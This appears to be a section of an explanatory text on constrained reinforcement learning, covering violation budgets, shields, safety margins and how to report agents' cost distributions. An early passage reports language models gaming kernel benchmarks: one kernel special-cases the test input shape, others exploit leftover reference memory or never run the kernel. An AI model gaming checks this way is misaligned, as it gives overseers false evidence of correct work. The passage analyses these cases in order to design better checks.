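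Sometimes an optimizer uses very little of its allowance. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used language models to search for programs that pack 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius. The checker permitted overlaps of up to a millionth of the square's side. Shrinking each circle's radius by a hundred-millionth made the solution exact, so the overlaps used no more than about 2 per cent of the allowance. The tolerance made the search easier but contributed almost nothing to the record, because the shrinking reduced the total radius by only 0.00000026, while the improvement on the previous record was about 0.00012.

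### Using a tolerance or defeating the check

An incorrect kernel can pass a test without using any of the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so returning them unchanged produced zero error. The kernel did this whenever the input had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and it scored a speedup of 374 times. For any other dimensions, it did the real calculation.

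Models can also exploit faults in the checking program. *Kevin* (2025) reports a bug in KernelBench that let a kernel reuse memory still holding the reference answer, so a kernel that computed only part of its output could pass. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes generated code that includes a kernel but never runs it.

Tampering changes the check itself, for example by raising the tolerance or overwriting the recorded score. This makes the record false, whereas the faulty softmax kernel's record is accurate because its output really was within 0.01 of the right answer. An investigator can separate these cases by running an untouched copy of the check where the kernel can't access the reference answer. A result that depended on tampering or leftover memory will fail. The softmax kernel will pass again, and will fail only when the investigator measures its error relative to the correct output.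 The ReLU kernel will pass both tests unless the inputs include a negative number.

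## How can an allowance be written so that using it does little harm?

An optimizer that gains from violations tends to use whatever its rule permits, so a designer can reduce the harm by changing what the rule permits. A limit of 25 on average cost lets a car incur a cost of 100 on one trip in four. Applying the same limit to each trip would rule that out, but the agent would then need to know how much of that trip's budget it has already used.

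### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Suppose a car may spend at most 10 seconds outside its lane on any trip. On half of all trips, traffic forces it out for 10 seconds before the midpoint, and on the rest it stays in its lane until then. After the midpoint, it can either take a shortcut that puts it outside the lane for 10 seconds and earns a reward of 1, or stay in its lane and earn 0.5.

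| Policy | Average reward | Average time outside | Longest time outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the shortcut | 0.5 | 5 s | 10 s |
| Take it on a random half of trips | 0.75 | 10 s | 20 s |
| Take it only with 10 seconds left | 0.75 | 10 s | 10 s |

The second policy would satisfy a limit on the average, but it breaks the per-trip limit on a quarter of trips. The third earns as much and never breaks that limit. A car that can't observe its remaining budget has to use the first policy. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* that a policy should depend on the remaining budget as well as the state, and this example adapts one of theirs.

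Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a training method on this idea. The agent observes its remaining budget *z*, which starts at *d*, and loses its normal reward once it has overspent:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad \tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0\end{cases}$$

The method changes only the agent's observations and rewards, so it works with any standard training algorithm. Its guarantee that no episode exceeds the budget holds only in the limit as the penalty *n* grows without bound. With a finite penalty, an agent may still risk exceeding the budget if it gains enough reward by doing so. The penalty can also be too large. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which Sootla and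 colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

Although the double pendulum moves deterministically, agents with a limit on average cost put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. The budget-aware agent had to meet the same limit from every start, and it performed best overall. In a simpler pendulum task, budget-aware agents stayed within budget in every test episode, while agents with average limits sometimes exceeded it. In robot navigation, a few episodes still went over budget. Tetteh and Fleming got much worse results with a visible budget, so the method can't make up for an agent's failure to learn to avoid hazards.

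The method also doesn't prevent violations during training. *Simmer*, a related method, schedules the budget over training, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that this made exploration safer in experiments.

A per-trip limit stops an agent from offsetting a dangerous trip with safe ones, but the agent can still choose when to use its budget. A car that may cut 25 of 100 corners can choose the 25 next to a school if those save the most time. Discounting adds an incentive to wait, because the update divides unused budget by γ, which makes it grow. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes about 68 after 100 steps without a violation. Sootla and colleagues prevented this growth in their experiments by setting γ to 1 for the safety budget.

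A strict limit can also make the agent keep a reserve. If the forced departure came after the shortcut, a car that must never exceed 10 seconds would have to skip the shortcut on every trip. But it would have no reason to keep a reserve after the last place where traffic could force it out. A finite penalty is less likely to preserve the reserve. With a 1 per cent chance of a later forced departure and a total penalty of 40 for exceeding the limit, the expected penalty would be 0.4, so the car would take the shortcut to gain 0.5.

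### Why strict limits can be hard to compute

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that the running total may never exceed:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every } k\Big]=1$$

If costs can't be negative, this is the same as a limit on each episode's total. Negative costs can represent events such as refuelling. A car must not run out of fuel, even if it would fill up later.

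Randomizing no longer helps under such a constraint. For every randomized policy, McMahan and Zhu construct a deterministic one that earns at least as much reward and still stays within the budget. However, the best deterministic policy is hard to find. Suppose that at each step the agent may take or leave an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight counts against the budget. The agent then has to solve the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard.

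These results describe the worst case. The amount of computation depends on how many different running totals the agent might face, and a car that counts whole seconds up to 25 has only 26 possible totals. With arbitrary fractional costs, the exact method took about a minute on a problem with 15 steps. A version that rounds the costs solved problems with 100 steps in two seconds, but it can go slightly over budget.

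### Turning a total into a limit per step

A budget for a whole trip permits a short burst of dangerous driving. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and uses the result as a limit on the next action:

$$\tau_t=g_t\,\frac{B-C_t}{T-t+\epsilon}$$

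*B* is the budget, *C* is the cost so far, *T* is the length of the episode, and ε prevents division by zero. The factor *g* is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. If the policy proposes an action whose cost exceeds τ, a program called a shield replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps and *g* equal to 1, the threshold starts at 0.025. It stays there if the agent uses exactly that much at every step, which spreads the cost evenly, but it rises if the agent uses less. After 500 steps without any cost it is 0.05, and after 990 it is 2.5. If every unsafe step costs 1, the formula bans violations for most of the episode and then permits one at nearly every one of the last 25 steps. A designer could cap the threshold at its starting value, but with these costs that would ban violations altogether. The formula therefore suits costs that vary in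 size, such as how close a car comes to others.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic. Adding the shield to an otherwise unchanged driving policy reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The tests didn't include a shield with a fixed threshold, so they don't show how much the budget formula contributed. The method's guarantee also assumes that an action within the threshold is always available, which isn't true when a van is pushing the car out of its lane.

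Removing every action that would exceed the remaining budget is a simpler way to keep an agent within it. Mguni, Yang and colleagues do this in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* for budgets on interventions, in problems such as restocking a warehouse. Doing nothing uses none of the budget in their setting, so the agent always has a permitted action. Their agent learns when an intervention is worth the budget it uses, and its advantage over simpler agents disappears when interventions are unlimited. Problems with violation budgets often lack an action that uses none of the budget.

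### Checking whether the rest of the trip is affordable

An action can cost nothing now and still make later costs unavoidable. A robot might enter a narrow corridor safely and then have to pass close to someone to get out. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, therefore permit an action only if the least expected cost from that action onwards fits within the remaining budget δ:

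$$Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$$

In a deterministic setting, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget as it goes, and a deterministic policy keeps to the limit exactly when all its actions pass this test. When chance is involved, a permitted action can lead to a state from which even the safest behaviour is expected to cost more than what is left. Brahmanage and Kumar handle this by adjusting the budget for luck:

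$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

*V\** is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 and the safest behaviour has an expected cost of 4, which leaves 6 to spare. The robot takes the safest action, but a crowd appears and raises the lowest expected cost to 9. Without discounting, its budget becomes 9 + (10 − 4) = 15, so it still has 6 to spare. If it had chosen an action with an expected cost 3 higher than the safest one, it would have only 3 to spare. Taking extra risk reduces the robot's spare budget, but good or bad luck doesn't change it.

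Because of this adjustment, the method guarantees only that the expected cost stays within the budget. It stops a car from ever choosing a trip that is certain to cost four times the budget, but it permits gambles. Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a choice between a certain cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, with a budget of 0.5. The gamble earns more and its expected cost is within budget, but half of all episodes cost twice the budget.

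Brahmanage and Kumar train agents on recorded data, so the agents don't have to violate any constraints to learn. On each of 38 standard tasks, the agents stayed within the allowance on average, using 57, 67 and 81 per cent of it in the three groups of tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method on a simulated ship in heavy traffic in the Singapore Strait. The rate of close encounters was 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains in the data, but the ship reached its goal on only 88 per cent of trips.

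The proofs assume that the agent knows the lowest expected cost exactly, but in practice a neural network estimates it. If the captains in the recorded data never tried a safer manoeuvre, the estimate may count an avoidable risk as unavoidable.

### Training to a stricter limit

A designer who is unsure of an agent's true cost can train it to a limit below the real one. If the only error comes from testing a limited number of episodes, a reasonable choice is

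$$d_{\text{train}}=d-k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of cost between episodes, *N* is the number of test episodes and *k* sets the level of confidence. A value of about 1.64 gives roughly 95 per cent confidence that the true average is within *d*, if the number of episodes is large enough.

The margin depends heavily on how the agent spreads its violations. Consider again the three cars that each cut an average of 25 corners, tested on 100 trips:

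| How the car cuts corners | Standard deviation per trip | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 corners on a quarter of trips | 43.3 | 7.1 |
| Each corner with probability 0.25 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Exactly 25 on every trip | 0 | 0 |

More testing reduces the margin, and with 10,000 trips the first car would need a margin of only 0.7. But more testing doesn't correct a systematic error. If the cost sensor misses a fifth of all violations, the designer has to train to a measured cost of 20, no matter how many episodes they test. The margin also has to be larger if the designer picks the best of many tested policies.

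McMahan and Zhu use a margin to correct for rounding. Their fast method rounds each cost down to a multiple of some unit, so over 100 steps with a unit of 0.01, the true total can exceed the calculated one by at most 1. Planning with a budget of *B* − 1 guarantees a total within *B*. Even a small margin can greatly reduce reward under a strict limit. For example, if the most valuable action has a cost of exactly 10, lowering the budget from 10 to 9 rules it out. In their tests on random problems, though, the stricter limit reduced reward very little.

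A stricter limit on average cost makes violations rarer but no less severe. Lowering the first car's limit from 25 to 18 reduces its dangerous trips from 25 in a hundred to 18, but each still has a cost of 100. A low enough limit also controls the worst cases. Because costs can't be negative, the worst tenth of trips can average at most ten times the overall average, so a limit of 2.5 keeps the average for the worst tenth within 25. But the first car's reward would then fall from 5.5 to 4.15, while the third car already meets the same limit on the worst tenth with a reward of 5.5.

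A margin can also serve as a reserve for emergencies if the training environment leaves those emergencies out. If the training environment includes them, the agent will learn to use all of the stricter limit, and the reserve will be only the difference between the two limits.

### Excusing violations that a disturbance forced

The rules so far treat a swerve to avoid a van the same as a shortcut on an empty road. To allow only the swerve, a designer needs a counterfactual test of whether the agent could have complied. A violation was forced if no action available after the disturbance would have avoided it.

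If an allowance covers only unavoidable violations, what it excuses depends on the moment from which avoidability is judged. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least a metre from people while it is moving. It is travelling at 1 metre per second when someone steps out 1.1 metres ahead and stands still. If it reacts instantly and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it stops 0.85 metres from the person. The violation was unavoidable once the person appeared, but the robot could have avoided it by travelling at half the speed, since it would then have needed only about 0.06 metres to stop. If the test starts early enough, it excuses nothing, because the robot could always have stayed in its charging station.

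The designer therefore has to specify how the robot may behave before a disturbance, for example by setting a speed limit for each corridor. The allowance then covers a violation only if the robot was within the speed limit and, once the person appeared, had no way to satisfy the safety constraint. This test should use only information that was available to the robot at the time, because hindsight makes many accidents look avoidable.

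Applying the test requires a record of the surroundings and a model that can predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The model also has to predict how people would have reacted, since the van might not have drifted over if the car had left more room. An investigator can check a few serious incidents this way, but an automated test will make mistakes. If it excuses too many violations, the agent can learn which shortcuts pass for emergencies.

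Brahmanage and Kumar's budget update is a rough automatic version, because it counts only expected cost above the unavoidable minimum against the agent's budget. It removes the need to label each violation but depends on the same kind of prediction.

Excusing forced violations also affects where an agent chooses to go. If forced violations don't count against a robot, it has no reason to avoid a crowded corridor where people often step out in front of it. A limit on all violations, forced or not, gives it a reason to avoid that corridor.

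### Combining the limits for one robot

A single limit leaves the other dimensions of harm free, so a designer can limit severity, duration and frequency together. For the delivery robot, the basic rule still requires a distance of one metre from people while it is moving. Its allowance could combine these limits:

- The robot never drives to within half a metre of anyone. If a person comes closer, it brakes as hard as it can.
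- A violation lasts at most two seconds, followed by a hold time of 18 seconds.
- At most six violations may occur in any rolling hour.
- At most two of those six may be unforced, and a forced violation may occur during the hold time.

The table adds the limits in stages. The columns assume that the forced-violation test works correctly.

| Behaviour | Duration and hold time only | With distance and count limits | With a limit on unforced violations |
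|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a person who steps out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Brakes for a second person ten seconds later | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Passes someone at 0.2 m for one second | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Passes people too closely for 2 s in every 20 s | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Makes six close passes within two minutes, then none for an hour | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
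| Makes two close passes an hour to save time | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chooses a corridor where people step out six times an hour | Allowed if they are far enough apart | Allowed if they are far enough apart | Allowed |

With only the duration and hold time, the robot could spend six minutes of every hour too close to people, with no limit on how close. Adding the distance and count limits reduces this to 12 seconds an hour. The last limit reduces the time it can choose to spend this way to four seconds. A designer can work out this worst case before training and decide whether it is acceptable, which isn't possible with a limit on average cost alone.

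The limits still allow some bad behaviour. The robot can use both unforced violations on the same person, and an optimizer that saves time by passing closely will make each pass at half a metre. The robot can also keep choosing busy corridors. Even if it drives perfectly, it will break its limit if a seventh person steps out within the hour.

The rule for what the robot does once it reaches the limit can help with the last two problems. Suppose it must travel at half speed after its sixth violation until the rolling window has room for another. It can then stop in time for more of the people who step out, whereas a penalty for the seventh violation would not protect the person in front of it. It also loses time if it chooses corridors that use up its allowance.

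Combining limits makes the task harder to learn, because the agent needs to observe how long the current violation has lasted, how much hold time remains and when the recent violations occurred. Several limits can also conflict, and checking whether any policy satisfies them all may be difficult, as the result on two budgets shows. This robot avoids one common conflict because the basic rule applies only while it is moving, so it can always end a violation by stopping.

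### Hidden and randomized limits

Hiding a fixed limit from an agent, so that it can't time its violations to the limit, doesn't help when the training program uses that limit. Lagrangian training can bring an agent's violations up to a limit that the agent never observes.

Randomizing the limit works better, but often no better than openly setting a stricter one. Suppose the robot's deadline for moving away from a person is drawn uniformly at random between one and three seconds, and the penalty for overstaying is 5. If each second spent too close is worth 1 to the robot, staying from the first second to the second gains 1 but adds 2.5 to the expected penalty. The robot will leave after one second, as it would under a fixed one-second deadline. If the penalty were below 2, it would stay for the full three seconds.

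The main objection is that uncertainty hinders legitimate use. A robot that needs 1.5 seconds to get safely round someone would miss the random deadline a quarter of the time. It might then brake in front of the person when moving past would have been safer. Sootla and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent's observations. The agent left part of its budget unused and performed much worse at its task. Removing this information did little harm in the simpler pendulum task, where every episode started in nearly the same way.

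Random inspection avoids this problem. The American air-quality monitors described earlier ran on a published schedule, which let cities reduce pollution just on the monitored days. If the schedule had been unpredictable, cities would still have known the exact limit, but they couldn't have timed their reductions to match it.

### What to report

A developer who reports only the average cost leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the harm. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. A report should therefore give the whole distribution of cost per episode, or at least the share of episodes over the limit and the average excess. Even a standard deviation can be a useful warning. On one button-pressing task,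 Brahmanage and Kumar report a cost of 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of any single run.

The timing of violations can show how an agent uses its allowance. For the delivery robot, each log entry should record when the violation began, how long it lasted, the closest distance and how much allowance was left. It should also record whether the violation was forced and the evidence for that. If many violations last just under two seconds and occur on otherwise empty stretches of corridor with a single pedestrian, the robot is probably using the allowance to save time. A rise in violations near the end of each shift would suggest that it is using up allowance that is about to expire.

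Clustering has to be measured separately, because six violations in an hour could be six separate incidents or the robot passing too close to one person six times. The shortest gap between violations and the highest count in any ten minutes would distinguish the two cases. So would the highest number of violations involving the same person, if the robot can track people without identifying them.

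A report should also give the agent's distance above or below the limit, with the uncertainty of the estimate, and preferably at several limits. Moghimi and Ávila Pires covered several limits without extra training by running one policy with a range of budgets and plotting the return and cost for each. Such a plot shows how much reward each extra unit of allowance brings, so a designer can lower the limit to the point beyond which the extra reward no longer justifies the harm.
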